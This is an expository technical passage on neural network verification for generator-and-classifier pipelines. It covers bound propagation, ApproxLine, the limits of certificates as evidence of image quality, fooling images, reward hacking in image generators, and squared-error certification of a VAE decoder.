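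*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this with a penalty. Where *z* is at least 0, subtracting β*z* for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.25, the bound becomes −0.15 for every *z*. The same kind of penalty tightens the limits inside the network. Subtracting β*z* from *z* + 0.5, with β = 1, shows that the input of the other ReLU is at least 0.5 in this case. That ReLU is then always active, and recomputing the bound gives exactly 0.1. The verifier tunes these penalties together with the slopes.

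Earlier complete verifiers usually handled the restrictions by solving a linear program for each case. Wang and colleagues' method was up to a thousand times faster on a standard set of robustness problems for small colour photographs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) attributes the speedup to graphics processors, which can bound thousands of cases in parallel as ordinary matrix multiplications.

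### The average of two faces

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Boxes are convex, and so are the shapes that linear bounds describe. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, who worked with sequences of a turning head, pointed out that if a convex set of images contains a face turned to the left and its mirror image, it also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, in which two half-transparent faces overlap. The generator never produces this image, but the verifier still has to prove that the classifier gives it the right answer, and the classifier may well get it wrong.

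The averaged image remains even when the pipeline is treated as one network. Suppose a decoder draws the two-pixel image (ReLU(z), ReLU(−z)) for *z* between −1 and 1. The image is (1, 0) at *z* = 1, (0, 1) at *z* = −1, and (0, 0) at *z* = 0. The upper linear bounds for the two ReLUs are (1 + *z*)/2 and (1 − *z*)/2, which both equal 0.5 at *z* = 0. The bounds therefore allow the image (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two end images. Splitting the range at *z* = 0 removes it, because the image is exactly (*z*, 0) on the right half and (0, −*z*) on the left. A realistic decoder bends in many more places and may need many more splits.

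### Following a line through the network

The verifier that Mirman and colleagues built in 2020, ApproxLine, avoids the problem by following the line of latent vectors itself. The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), calls the verifier GenProve. The calculation starts with one straight segment, from encoding *e*₁ to encoding *e*₂, and runs through the decoder and then the classifier:

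1. At a layer of weighted sums, a straight segment stays straight, so the verifier only has to transform its two endpoints.
2. At a ReLU layer, the verifier cuts each segment wherever the input of some ReLU changes sign. Each resulting piece stays straight, and again only the endpoints need transforming.
3. When there are too many pieces, the verifier replaces some neighbouring short ones with a box that encloses them. From then on, interval arithmetic carries the box forward.
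4. At the output, the verifier checks whether every remaining segment and box meets the condition.

Without step 3 the result is exact, but the number of pieces grows quickly. A ReLU layer with *n* neurons can cut one straight piece in at most *n* places, so *L* such layers produce at most (*n* + 1)ᴸ pieces. This bound is polynomial in the network's width for a fixed number of layers, but exponential in depth. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* also uses the polynomial growth in width that segments allow. Each bend the decoder adds gives the classifier another piece to process, and Mirman and colleagues expect better generators to produce more pieces.

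Before each convolutional layer, the verifier goes through every chain with more than 1,000 points and replaces runs of short segments with boxes. A run ends at a segment longer than a chosen percentile of all the segment lengths, or when the run contains a set share of the points. For the faces, the threshold was the second percentile, so the boxes covered only very short segments. Small boxes add little error, and the long segments, which account for most of the change in the image, stay exact.

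To compute probabilities, each piece also has a weight, which is its share of the original latent segment. In a two-dimensional example from Mirman and colleagues, the decoder's output is a chain through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), and its four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A segment's weight does not depend on its length in the decoder's output. The segment from (−1, 3) to (−1, 3.5) is much shorter than the one before it but has the same weight, because each comes from a fifth of the latent segment.

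A ReLU layer follows. The segment from (1, 2) to (−1, 3) and the one from (−1, 3.5) to (1, 4.5) each cross zero in the first coordinate halfway along, so each splits into two pieces of weight 0.1. The chain now has six pieces, and the first five lie close together. The verifier replaces those five with a box running from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5), with weight 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The box and the remaining segment, which has weight 0.4, each take two points to store, so the verifier now tracks four points instead of seven.

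The last layer computes two class scores. Class 1 has the higher score everywhere in the box, so all of the box's 0.6 probability counts towards class 1. The remaining segment contains a point where the scores are 2.75 and 3, so part of it goes to class 2. Counting only the pieces that lie entirely in class 1 gives a lower bound of 0.6 on the probability of class 1, and counting every piece that touches class 1 gives an upper bound of 1. The verifier can close this gap because points are spread evenly along the segment, so it can cut the segment where the two scores are equal and count the exact share on each side. If that point were halfway along, the probability would be exactly 0.8. Only boxes that cross the boundary between classes leave a gap, because the verifier does not track how probability is spread inside a box.

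### What ApproxLine proved about faces

The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young". The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the attribute detector had 24,676. Mirman and colleagues took the line between the encodings of two photographs and asked, for each attribute, on what share of the line the detector gives the same answer as at the first photograph's encoding. They averaged this share over all the attributes and 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes.

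Each method had 60 seconds per problem. ApproxLine's lower and upper bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and it took under 30 seconds. The exact version often ran out of memory on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes. A fast method based on zonotopes proved nothing. A zonotope is a centre plus a list of directions, each with a coefficient between −1 and 1. Unlike a box, it can record that two pixels move together, but it is still convex.

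Random sampling did much worse than ApproxLine in this comparison, but the target was strict. Mirman and colleagues required a range 0.002 wide at 99.99% confidence, which can take about 3.8 million samples, compared with about 38,000 for a range ten times wider. They also assigned the range 0 to 1 whenever a method ran out of time, so a method's average width partly reflects how often that happened.

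Mirman and colleagues tested two more precise zonotope methods on handwritten digits only, because the face networks needed too much memory. On 100 pairs of digits, both methods finished in time but proved nothing. The exact method proved everything but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. The zonotope methods bounded the whole line at once. The comparisons did not include a convex method that first cuts the line into many parts, so they don't show how much splitting would have helped.

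For the turning head, ApproxLine proved that the classifier gives the same answer for 32 of the 40 attributes at every point on the line between one face and its mirror image. Its answers for some of the other eight change along the way. A second calculation compared four autoencoders by the average share of the line on which the classifier's answers stay correct. The lower and upper limits on that share differed by less than 0.000003, and each run took under 50 seconds.

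The moustache experiment used a direction vector in latent space derived from 80,000 training photographs. The line ran from one face's encoding to that encoding plus twice the vector. ApproxLine proved that the classifier's answers for 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", never change along the line. "No beard" is one of the other ten, and that answer holds on only about 83.5% of the line.

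The head and moustache proofs each cover only one face. The figures 32 and 30 count attributes, so they do not estimate how often the detector would behave this well on other people.

### The methods in current verifiers

The verifiers of 2025 and 2026 still use these calculations, usually several at once. α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the competition in both years, combines linear bounds, tuned slopes and penalties for neuron cuts. It also adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations of ReLU states, and on small networks it can use an integer-programming solver. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its developers' account of a new component, Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of a case that are already settled and uses what remains to tighten the bounds inside the network. On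 one family of control problems, it cut the running time by more than half.

Ladner and colleagues include similar descriptions for 2026. A new entrant, Agate, combines interval arithmetic with splitting of the input box. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It is useful to try first on a new pipeline because it quickly shows whether the problem needs anything more. CORA and PyRAT still use zonotopes, which they combine with splitting. PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones.

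NNV, nnenum and n2v use star sets, which are like zonotopes but allow any linear constraints on the coefficients. NNV first tries fast approximate star sets and runs an exact analysis only if they fail. The exact analysis cuts a set wherever a ReLU's input changes sign, as ApproxLine cuts a line, but it also works for sets with many dimensions. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, star sets, tuned linear bounds and splitting.

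None of these tool descriptions lists a method that tracks a line segment and boxes together, as ApproxLine does. A line between two encodings is still easy to express for a standard verifier, by adding a layer before the decoder that computes each point on the line from a single number *t* between 0 and 1, much as Le and colleagues computed every rotated point from one rotation. The pipeline then has one input, and the verifier can split the range of *t* as finely as it needs. Splitting the range also removes the averaged faces, because two images from the same short stretch of the line are nearly the same, and so is their average.

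## What a proved label says about the quality of the images

Suppose a verifier has certified that the classifier labels every image from a latent set *Z* as a 7. To conclude that the generator draws good 7s from *Z*, we would also need to know that the classifier labels only good 7s as 7s, and the verifier does not prove that.

### The missing step

Let *G*[*Z*] be the set of images that the generator makes from *Z*. Let *A* be the set of all images that the classifier labels 7, and *H* the set of all images that people would accept as good 7s. The certificate proves

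***G*[*Z*] ⊆ *A***

but the claim about quality is

***G*[*Z*] ⊆ *H***

Proving that the classifier accepts the generator's images doesn't prove that the images are good unless the classifier rejects every bad image the generator can make. A verifier can't check that condition, because nobody can write a formula that separates good images from bad ones.

High test accuracy doesn't show that a labeled image is a good one either. The MNIST test images are real handwritten digits, so a score of 99% shows that the classifier separates real 7s from real 1s and 3s. The score gives almost no information about how the classifier labels smudges and broken strokes, because the test set contains so few of them. An ordinary digit classifier also has ten outputs and none for "not a digit", so it gives even a blank image one of the ten labels.

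How far *A* and *H* differ depends on what "good" means. Of Fijalkow and Gupta's 100 generated digits, 96 were recognisable but only 63 were near-perfect in every grader's opinion. At least 33 were therefore recognisable but fell short of that standard, and a classifier that labelled images exactly as people do would accept them all.

Classifiers also make errors. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines two kinds by comparison with an "oracle", which stands for human judgement. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when the content, according to the oracle, does not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the content changes. Excess sensitivity makes a verifier reject sets of good images, and excess invariance lets it certify sets that contain bad ones.

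For the two-pixel decoder whose brightness always adds up to 2, the score is completely invariant. It is provably 1 for every image from (0, 2) through (1, 1) to (2, 0). If a good image has two equally bright pixels, only (1, 1) is good, but the certificate covers all the other images too. Loose bounds don't cause this problem. The score depends only on the sum of the pixels, so it stays the same when light moves from one pixel to the other.

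Larger pipelines have the same property. A ReLU network is linear within each small region of its inputs, so if it maps 32 latent numbers to 10 scores, then around almost any latent vector there are at least 22 independent directions in which the image can change slightly without changing any score. Some of this is desirable, since slant and stroke width should not affect the label. But one of those directions might open a gap in the stroke, and the certificate would still hold.

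### Three readings of one certificate

Mirman and colleagues point out that the same calculation can serve three goals, depending on which network the user already trusts.

| Trusted network | Assumption | What a proof shows | What a counterexample shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | It labels the generator's images as people would | Every image from *Z* has the right content | The generator draws something wrong |
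| Generator | Every image from *Z* really is a 7 | The classifier is right about all these images | The classifier mislabels a 7 |
| Neither | None | The two networks are consistent throughout *Z* | One of them is wrong, or the image has no clear label |

The proof tests the generator only if we trust the classifier. That is a strong assumption, because the classifier has to be right about the generator's images, including any malformed ones, as well as about real digits.

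Work on control often adopts the trusted-generator reading. Cai, Fan and Bak note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* that there is no known way to describe mathematically which images a camera could deliver when a vehicle is in a given state, so they train a conditional GAN to supply the images and verify the controller on those. The competition's taxiing problem has the same form. Both assume that the generator's images are good, so a successful proof can't be evidence that they are.

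When neither network can be trusted, the source of the required label matters. The face experiments used the detector's own answer at the start of the line, so an answer that is wrong along the whole line counts as perfectly consistent. The same problem arises if a decoder turns a 9 into an 8 and the property requires whatever label the classifier gives the decoded image. The required label is then "8", and the verifier may well prove the property. Requiring the original image's label would immediately produce a counterexample. The label should therefore come from the original image or the user's request, never from the pipeline.

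Consistency is still some evidence of quality, but how much depends on how often the verifier certifies bad boxes. Suppose that 90 of 100 latent boxes produce only good 7s and the other 10 contain malformed ones. If the verifier certifies 85 of the good boxes and 4 of the bad ones, then 4 of the 89 certified boxes are bad, or 4.5%, compared with 10% before. If it certifies 8 of the bad ones instead, the share is 8 of 93, or 8.6%, which is only slightly better than 10%.

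A team can estimate that rate for its own pipeline. It can damage the generator, for example by stopping its training early, confirm by eye that the images are bad, and run the same verification again. If the damaged generator still passes, the certificates are weak evidence that the undamaged one produces good images.

### Bad images that pass

A generator that produces the same image for every input passes the check, even if that image is a smudge that the classifier labels 7. This is also the easiest case to prove, because the output does not vary and so no bound is loose. More generally, images that vary less tend to give tighter bounds, so comparing generators by how many certificates can be proved for each in a fixed time may favour the worse generator.

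Classifiers also accept images that people cannot recognise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images by artificial evolution. They started from random noise, changed some pixels at random, and kept the new image whenever it scored higher for some class than any earlier image. Against a digit classifier with an error rate under 1%, each run took fewer than 50 rounds to find, for every digit, an unrecognisable image that the classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Requiring the score for 7 to exceed the other scores by a wide margin therefore does not rule out images like these.

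The same procedure was less effective on a classifier of ImageNet photographs. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was only about 22%, though images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small networks that compute a colour for each pixel position, and so are a kind of image generator. The median confidence rose to 88% after 5,000 rounds. These images often contained a fragment of the right object, such as the red stitching of a baseball on a white background, because a feature that distinguishes the class was enough for high confidence.

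Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class and retrained. The new digit classifiers rejected the old fooling images, but evolution still produced new ones, even after many rounds of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues also found images that two networks with different initial weights or designs both labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. This is another reason to train the checking classifier on different data.

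More recent classifiers have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) tests ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. Its method starts from a black image and makes 50,000 attempts to change it. Each attempt sets one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a random number and keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises. Median confidence reached 98.0% for ResNet-50 with 1.25% of the pixels changed, and 99.6% for the transformer with 3.6% changed. Retraining ResNet-50 on fooling images cut its median confidence under one older attack from about 80% to 2.6%, but the new method, with three times as many attempts, still reached 99.7%.

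Jacobsen and colleagues showed the opposite, that a picture can change completely while the output stays the same. They built an image classifier that turns a photograph into 1,000 class scores plus a large set of leftover values, and that can run backwards to recover the photograph exactly from the two together. They combined the scores of one photograph with the leftovers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave them exactly the first one's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. Its error rate was ordinary, 29.5% compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50. A gradient search achieved nearly the same effect on a standard ResNet-152, so the weakness does not come from the invertible design.

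Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a classifier that came with a certificate. For 87% of the MNIST test images, the certificate proved that the classifier would keep its correct label if each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of that size can turn some digits into others. For each of 100 test digits, the researchers looked for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to resemble it as closely as the limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

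On the 100 automatically altered digits, the classifier kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made ones, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was correct throughout, because it guaranteed only that the label would stay the same, and the label did so while the digit changed. The same thing can happen in a latent box that crosses the border between the 4s and the 9s, where a generator changes the digit instead of an attacker.

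All these bad images came from searching for images that fool the classifier. A decoder trained to copy digits does no such search, so it would be surprising if it produced television static. Its usual faults are blur, broken strokes and the wrong digit. The fooling experiments therefore prove that *A* contains many images outside *H*, but not that an ordinary generator produces them.

That defence is much weaker if the generator was trained to raise the score. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a network that draws images from written descriptions, to raise its scores from various automatic judges. One judge predicts which images people prefer, another detects whether the requested objects are present, and a third is a language model that checks the image against the description. Training generally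 raised the targeted score. But training on the preference score led to garish colours, and training on the object detector led to simple scenes with one thing in the middle. No judge, alone or combined with others, prevented structural faults such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then tested the judges on 202 pairs of images, each with one flawless image and one visibly faulty image for the same description. Counting ties as half, eight existing judges rated the flawless image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. A new judge, whose instructions Hong and colleagues tuned on about 200 examples of good and faulty images, got 80%.

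*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar collapse during training. The preference score kept rising while the images deteriorated at around step 160 and became badly oversaturated. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. A property that requires the score to stay above a threshold would be easier to satisfy after the collapse than before it.

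Verification can introduce a mild form of the same search. Someone who retrains a generator until the verifier succeeds, or tries latent boxes until one passes, is selecting for images that the classifier accepts. The resulting certificate is weaker evidence of image quality than one obtained on the first attempt, and some of the images should be checked with a classifier that wasn't used in the selection.

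### Good images that fail

A counterexample is more informative than an inconclusive result because it comes with a latent vector that someone can decode to see the image. This is an advantage over a certificate, which provides no particular image to inspect.

The counterexample image will sometimes be fine, because the classifier may be too sensitive and a verifier finds the worst point in the set, however rare it is. Automatic judges of realism are fragile in this way. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) tested whether models that handle both images and text could tell real photographs from generated ones. Structured noise added to the fine and coarse detail of an image made the models classify generated images as real and real ones as generated. A property that required the verdict "real" throughout a latent set could fail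 on an excellent image for the same reason.

A counterexample can also come from a badly chosen property. A latent set that runs from the 4s into the 9s is bound to contain one. The correct label may also change within the set, as it arguably does for "no beard" when a face gains a full moustache.

In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues put borderline counterexamples, where the network's output met the condition for a violation only to within 0.0001, in a separate category. These earned full points, but the organisers did not use them to penalise a tool that had proved the property. For a pipeline of decoder and classifier, a borderline counterexample means that two of the classifier's scores were practically tied, which doesn't indicate whether the image is good.

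To find the cause, show the decoded image to several people without telling them the expected label:

- If they call it a good 7, the classifier is wrong.
- If they call it a smudge or another digit, the generator is wrong.
- If they disagree with each other, the latent set probably extends too far.

One counterexample gives little information about how common the fault is. The verifier stops at the first one it finds, so it's worth searching for more and checking whether they look alike.

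### The competition's car generator

The stated aim of the competition's car problem is to check that the image is consistent with the requested distance, so the property does not constrain the discriminator's realism score. A grey frame with a dark blob in the middle would satisfy it if the estimated distance were right, even if the discriminator gave it the lowest possible realism score.

The property also concerns two networks at once. Let *d* be the requested distance, *t* the distance at which the image really shows the car, and *p* the discriminator's estimate. Then

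***p* − *d* = (*t* − *d*) + (*p* − *t*)**

The first bracket is the generator's error and the second is the discriminator's. The verifier limits only their sum, and the two errors can cancel. If the generator draws a car at 13 metres when the requested distance is 10, and the discriminator estimates 10, the sum is zero. Training may encourage this, because a generator rewarded for bringing the discriminator's estimate *p* close to the requested distance *d* learns to draw cars in the wrong place wherever the discriminator misjudges distances.

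A violation is ambiguous for the same reason. If the estimate leaves the permitted range, the car may be in the wrong place, or the discriminator may have given a wrong estimate for a car in the right place. Measuring the car's position in the decoded counterexample would distinguish these cases.

To turn the certificate into a statement about the image, we need a limit *e* on the discriminator's error for generated images. If requests run from 9 to 11 metres and the permitted estimates from 8.5 to 11.5, as before, the certificate guarantees that the estimate is within 2.5 metres of the request, so the distance of the car in the image is within 2.5 + *e* metres of it. If *e* is half a metre, the car is only guaranteed to be within 3 metres of a requested distance of about 10. *e* is also hard to establish, because measurements on real photographs give typical errors and don't reliably limit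 the error on the worst generated image.

The verifier could also check the realism score, requiring it to stay above a threshold for every input in the set. This would take little extra computation, since the verifier already computes bounds through nearly all of the same network. The check would rule out the grey frame, provided the discriminator scores it as fake, and would also detect a fault that appears only in a small part of the latent set.

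A proof that the discriminator's score stays above a threshold would still be weak evidence of realism. The generator was trained to raise that score, and the discriminator learned only to separate real images from those this generator produced during training, so its scores are unreliable for other kinds of fault. A high threshold would also fail a perfect generator. If GAN training reached its ideal end point, generated images would be indistinguishable from real ones and the discriminator would score them all at chance, so a low score would not indicate a fault.

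A realism score from a better source could be more useful. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trained a generator with an adversarial reward built on a general-purpose vision network instead of a fixed predictor of human preferences. In one comparison, people preferred the generator's images on aesthetics 72.4% of the time, which is evidence that such a score follows something people care about. But this evidence comes from training, where the score only has to be right on average, while a certificate depends on the score at its worst point.

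### What classifier scores do measure

A classifier's score can still be some evidence of image quality. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used classifiers trained to keep the same label under small worst-case changes to the pixels. It started with a blurry image drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the photographs of one class, then changed the pixels step by step to raise the classifier's score for that class. This kind of search tends to produce invisible or meaningless changes with an ordinary classifier, but with the robust ones it produced recognisable animals and objects. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) calls the effect "perceptually aligned gradients" and uses it to steer diffusion models, another kind of image generator.

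For a pipeline, this means that the images a robust classifier accepts are probably closer to those people accept, at least in the directions that raise the score. The images from Santurkar and colleagues still had flaws. Their Inception Score on ImageNet was 259, better than the 233 of BigGAN, then a leading generator. But their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the good Inception Score to the images being "essentially adversarial examples", which other classifiers also label with confidence.

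Robustness training can also make a classifier ignore changes that matter to people. Tramèr and colleagues tested classifiers on digits altered within the 0.4 limit that people agreed had become a different digit. An ordinary classifier matched the new human label 51% of the time. Five robust ones matched it between 8% and 27% of the time, although three of the five had been built to resist smaller or different changes. Training with rotated and shifted digits improved the agreement, but it stayed below the ordinary classifier's. Certificates are easier to get with a robust classifier because it is less sensitive, but if it was trained to resist changes that alter the content, each certificate covers more images that people would reject. The sensible choice is a classifier that resists only changes too small to alter the content, though Tramèr and colleagues caution that even modest robustness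 training made their classifiers somewhat too invariant.

Classifiers can also be used to evaluate a whole collection of generated images. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, trained a classifier only on generated images and tested it on real photographs. If the generator reproduces the range of real images in each class, the classifier should do as well as one trained on real images. The table gives some of their results for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. "Top-1" is the share of photographs for which the classifier's top-ranked class is correct.

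| Training images | Top-1 accuracy on real photographs | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 332 |
| Real photographs, compressed and decoded by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.9% | 204 |
| VQ-VAE-2, a kind of autoencoder | 54.8% | 43 |
| BigGAN-deep, best setting | 42.7% | 109 |
| BigGAN-deep, latent numbers kept close to zero | 5.1% | 339 |

The accuracy score is informative. When the classifier was allowed five guesses per image, its accuracy fell from 91.5% after training on real images to 65.9% after training on BigGAN-deep's. The drop was surprising because BigGAN-deep's images looked nearly photographic. The score also revealed failures on particular classes. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images misclassified every real photograph of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas. *Conditional Generation from Unconditional Diffusion Models using Denoiser Representations*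 (2023) later used the same score to compare ways of steering diffusion models.

The Inception Score is closer to what a verifier certifies, because it is high when a fixed classifier labels each image confidently and the labels are well spread. BigGAN-deep's least varied images scored higher than real photographs, although a classifier trained on those generated images was almost useless. The fixed classifier's confidence may have been justified for each image, since keeping the latent numbers near zero tends to make images cleaner but less varied. The score also fell by 128 points when VQ-VAE-2 compressed and decoded real photographs, although Ravuri and Vinyals describe the results as nearly identical to the originals.

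A high accuracy score also has limits. Ravuri and Vinyals note that a generator that memorised its training images would get a perfect score. In principle, a generator that outputs real images part of the time and pure noise otherwise could also get one, because the noise need not disturb what the classifier learns from the real images. A verifier that covers every latent vector might catch the noise if the classifier gave it the wrong label.

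### Checking by eye

The direct way to close the gap between *A* and *H* is to have people look at the images. Suppose someone decodes 300 latent vectors drawn at random from *Z* and judges each image by whatever standard matters. If the true share of bad images were 1%, the chance that all 300 are good would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if all 300 are good, the share of bad images is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If one is bad, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

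Looking at 300 images takes 50 minutes at ten seconds each. The result doesn't depend on a certificate, a verifier, trust in the classifier or the size of the generator. Viewing the images side by side can also reveal a lack of variety, which a proof about single images cannot do.

The limit holds only if the latent vectors come from the same distribution that the finished system will use. If the judge overlooks a fifth of the bad images, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 flawless images, which take more than eight hours to check.

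The certificate adds a proof that no bad image gets a label other than 7, however rare such images might have been. The limit on bad images labelled 7 still comes entirely from the people's judgements. Because the certificate covers every vector in *Z*, it also holds when someone chooses the latent vectors deliberately. The 1% limit no longer applies then, because an attacker or an optimiser can search for vectors that produce bad images.

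A system that can run the classifier on each image before using it can get the same protection more easily, without a proof, by discarding any image that isn't labeled 7. The certificate adds a guarantee, in advance, that the system will never have to discard an image. This is useful if the system has no time to draw another image or nothing to fall back on, but it doesn't make the images any better.

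## Proving limits on the images themselves

A label reveals little about an image because so many different images share it. One remedy is to drop the classifier and put the condition on the pixels. In the two-pixel network that draws (1 + *z*, 1 − *z*), the classifier's score was 1 for every *z*. Take the evenly bright image (1, 1) as the reference. The squared error of a generated image is

**z² + (−z)² = 2z²**

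A property that limits this error to 0.5 holds for *z* between −0.5 and 0.5 but fails when the latent set extends beyond that range. The property therefore distinguishes images that the score could not. Its usefulness depends on choosing a good reference image and limit.

### Reconstruction error of a digit decoder

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, proved a condition like this for the decoder of a VAE trained on MNIST. For a real digit *s*, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each latent number, which together describe the cloud of latent vectors belonging to *s*. The property is:

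**for every *z* with |*zᵢ* − μᵢ| ≤ ασᵢ for all *i*, ‖*s* − *G*(*z*)‖² ≤ τ**

‖*s* − *G*(*z*)‖² is the squared error summed over all pixels, τ is the largest error allowed, and α sets the size of the box. Scaling by σᵢ adjusts the box's width for each latent number, so nobody has to guess one ε for all of them. The error is measured against the original digit rather than the decoder's copy of it, so a decoder that blurs *s* or redraws it as something else has a large error even at the centre of the box.

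Dathathri and colleagues set τ to 40.97, the median squared distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit with a different label. If this error were spread evenly over the 784 pixels, each pixel would be off by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

Linear methods handle this condition badly because a square is not linear. Take a decoder with two latent numbers, each between −1 and 1, whose two pixels differ from the reference by *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂. The squared error is

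**(z₁ + z₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)² = 2z₁² + 2z₂²**

which is at most 4. Each square can reach 4 on its own, but never at the same latent vector as the other. A linear method that bounds the squares one at a time has to put a straight line above each of them. Over a range from −2 to 2, the lowest such line is the constant 4. The two limits add up to 8, twice the true maximum, even though this decoder has no ReLUs. Interval arithmetic also gives 8.

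The exact answer comes from keeping track of products. The two squares contain +2*z*₁*z*₂ and −2*z*₁*z*₂, which cancel. Semidefinite relaxation does the same for a whole network:

1. Write each ReLU, with input *v* and output *y*, as the inequalities *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *v* and *y*(*y* − *v*) ≤ 0. Together they force *y* to equal the larger of 0 and *v*, so nothing is lost.
2. Find limits *l* and *u* on every value *x* in the network by bound propagation, and write them as (*x* − *l*)(*x* − *u*) ≤ 0.
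3. Make a table of the products of all pairs of values. The squared error and all the inequalities are now weighted sums of single values and entries in the table.
4. Look for the largest squared error over all tables that are positive semidefinite, including tables that no actual list of values could produce. A table is positive semidefinite if using it to compute the square of any weighted sum of the values never gives a negative number.

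Every real table passes the test in step 4, so the computed maximum can't be lower than the true one, which makes the method sound. Allowing the extra tables makes the problem solvable, but it can also make the limit too high.

Standard solvers for such problems would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations, the values that its neurons compute. Dathathri and colleagues' method needs memory proportional only to the number of activations. They attach adjustable multipliers to the inequalities, as Dvijotham and colleagues did for probabilities, and tune them by gradient descent. Each step requires the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix, which they approximate in about 0.2 seconds for the VAE. They use the exact calculation, which takes two hours, only for the final certificate.

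They tested 100 digits on a convolutional decoder with about 10,000 activations. They proved the property for half the digits at α of roughly 0.5. Interval arithmetic proved it for half only when α was about 0.01, a box fifty times narrower. Each proof took up to seven hours on one graphics card, so all 100 could have taken four weeks. The VAE experiment did not include linear bounds with splitting of the latent box, which might have done well on a decoder with few inputs.

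A gradient attack searched for violations. Up to α of about 0.1, the share of digits that resisted the attack was close to the share with a proof. For larger boxes, the gap between the two shares widened, leaving some digits with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Even α = 0.5 covers little of what the encoder produces. A number drawn from a Gaussian lies within half a standard deviation of the mean 38% of the time. With only eight latent numbers, all eight fall in that range about once in 2,000 draws. Covering 95% of draws would take an α of about 2.7.

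### What a squared-error limit lets through

Since 40.97 is a median, half of the images in MNIST have a real image of a different digit within the limit. For those images, a decoder could, for example, replace a 4 with a well-drawn 9 and still satisfy the property.

A generator could also pass by drawing nothing. A thin handwritten 1 might be 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide, white on black. A completely black image differs from it in 40 pixels, so the squared error is 40 and the black image passes. If a perfect copy of the 1 is shifted sideways by two pixels, the 40 original pixels turn black and 40 others turn white, so the error is 80 and the copy fails.

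Blurred averages easily satisfy the condition. If the decoder outputs the pixel-by-pixel average of *s* and another image, each pixel's difference from *s* is halved, so the squared error is a quarter of that between the two images. For a 4 and a 9 with a squared error of 40.97 between them, the half-transparent overlay has an error of about 10.2 from either. Decoders trained on squared error tend to produce such averages, so training encourages a fault that the condition easily allows.

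With a small enough τ, the proof gives some information about an image's content as well as its closeness to *s*. If τ is less than a quarter of the squared distance from *s* to the nearest digit with a different label, every image that passes is closer to *s* than to any differently labelled digit in the collection, which excludes the half-and-half overlay. For a digit at the median distance, τ must be below about 10.2. Such a proof is harder to obtain, because a decoder whose ordinary copy of *s* already has an error of 11 fails at the centre of the box.

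### Limits on each pixel

Limiting each pixel separately excludes the black image. If no pixel may differ from the reference by more than 0.1, no stroke can disappear, and the total squared error can't exceed 7.84. For 784 pixels this takes 1,568 conditions, an upper and a lower limit for each pixel, and an ordinary verifier can handle them because they are all linear.

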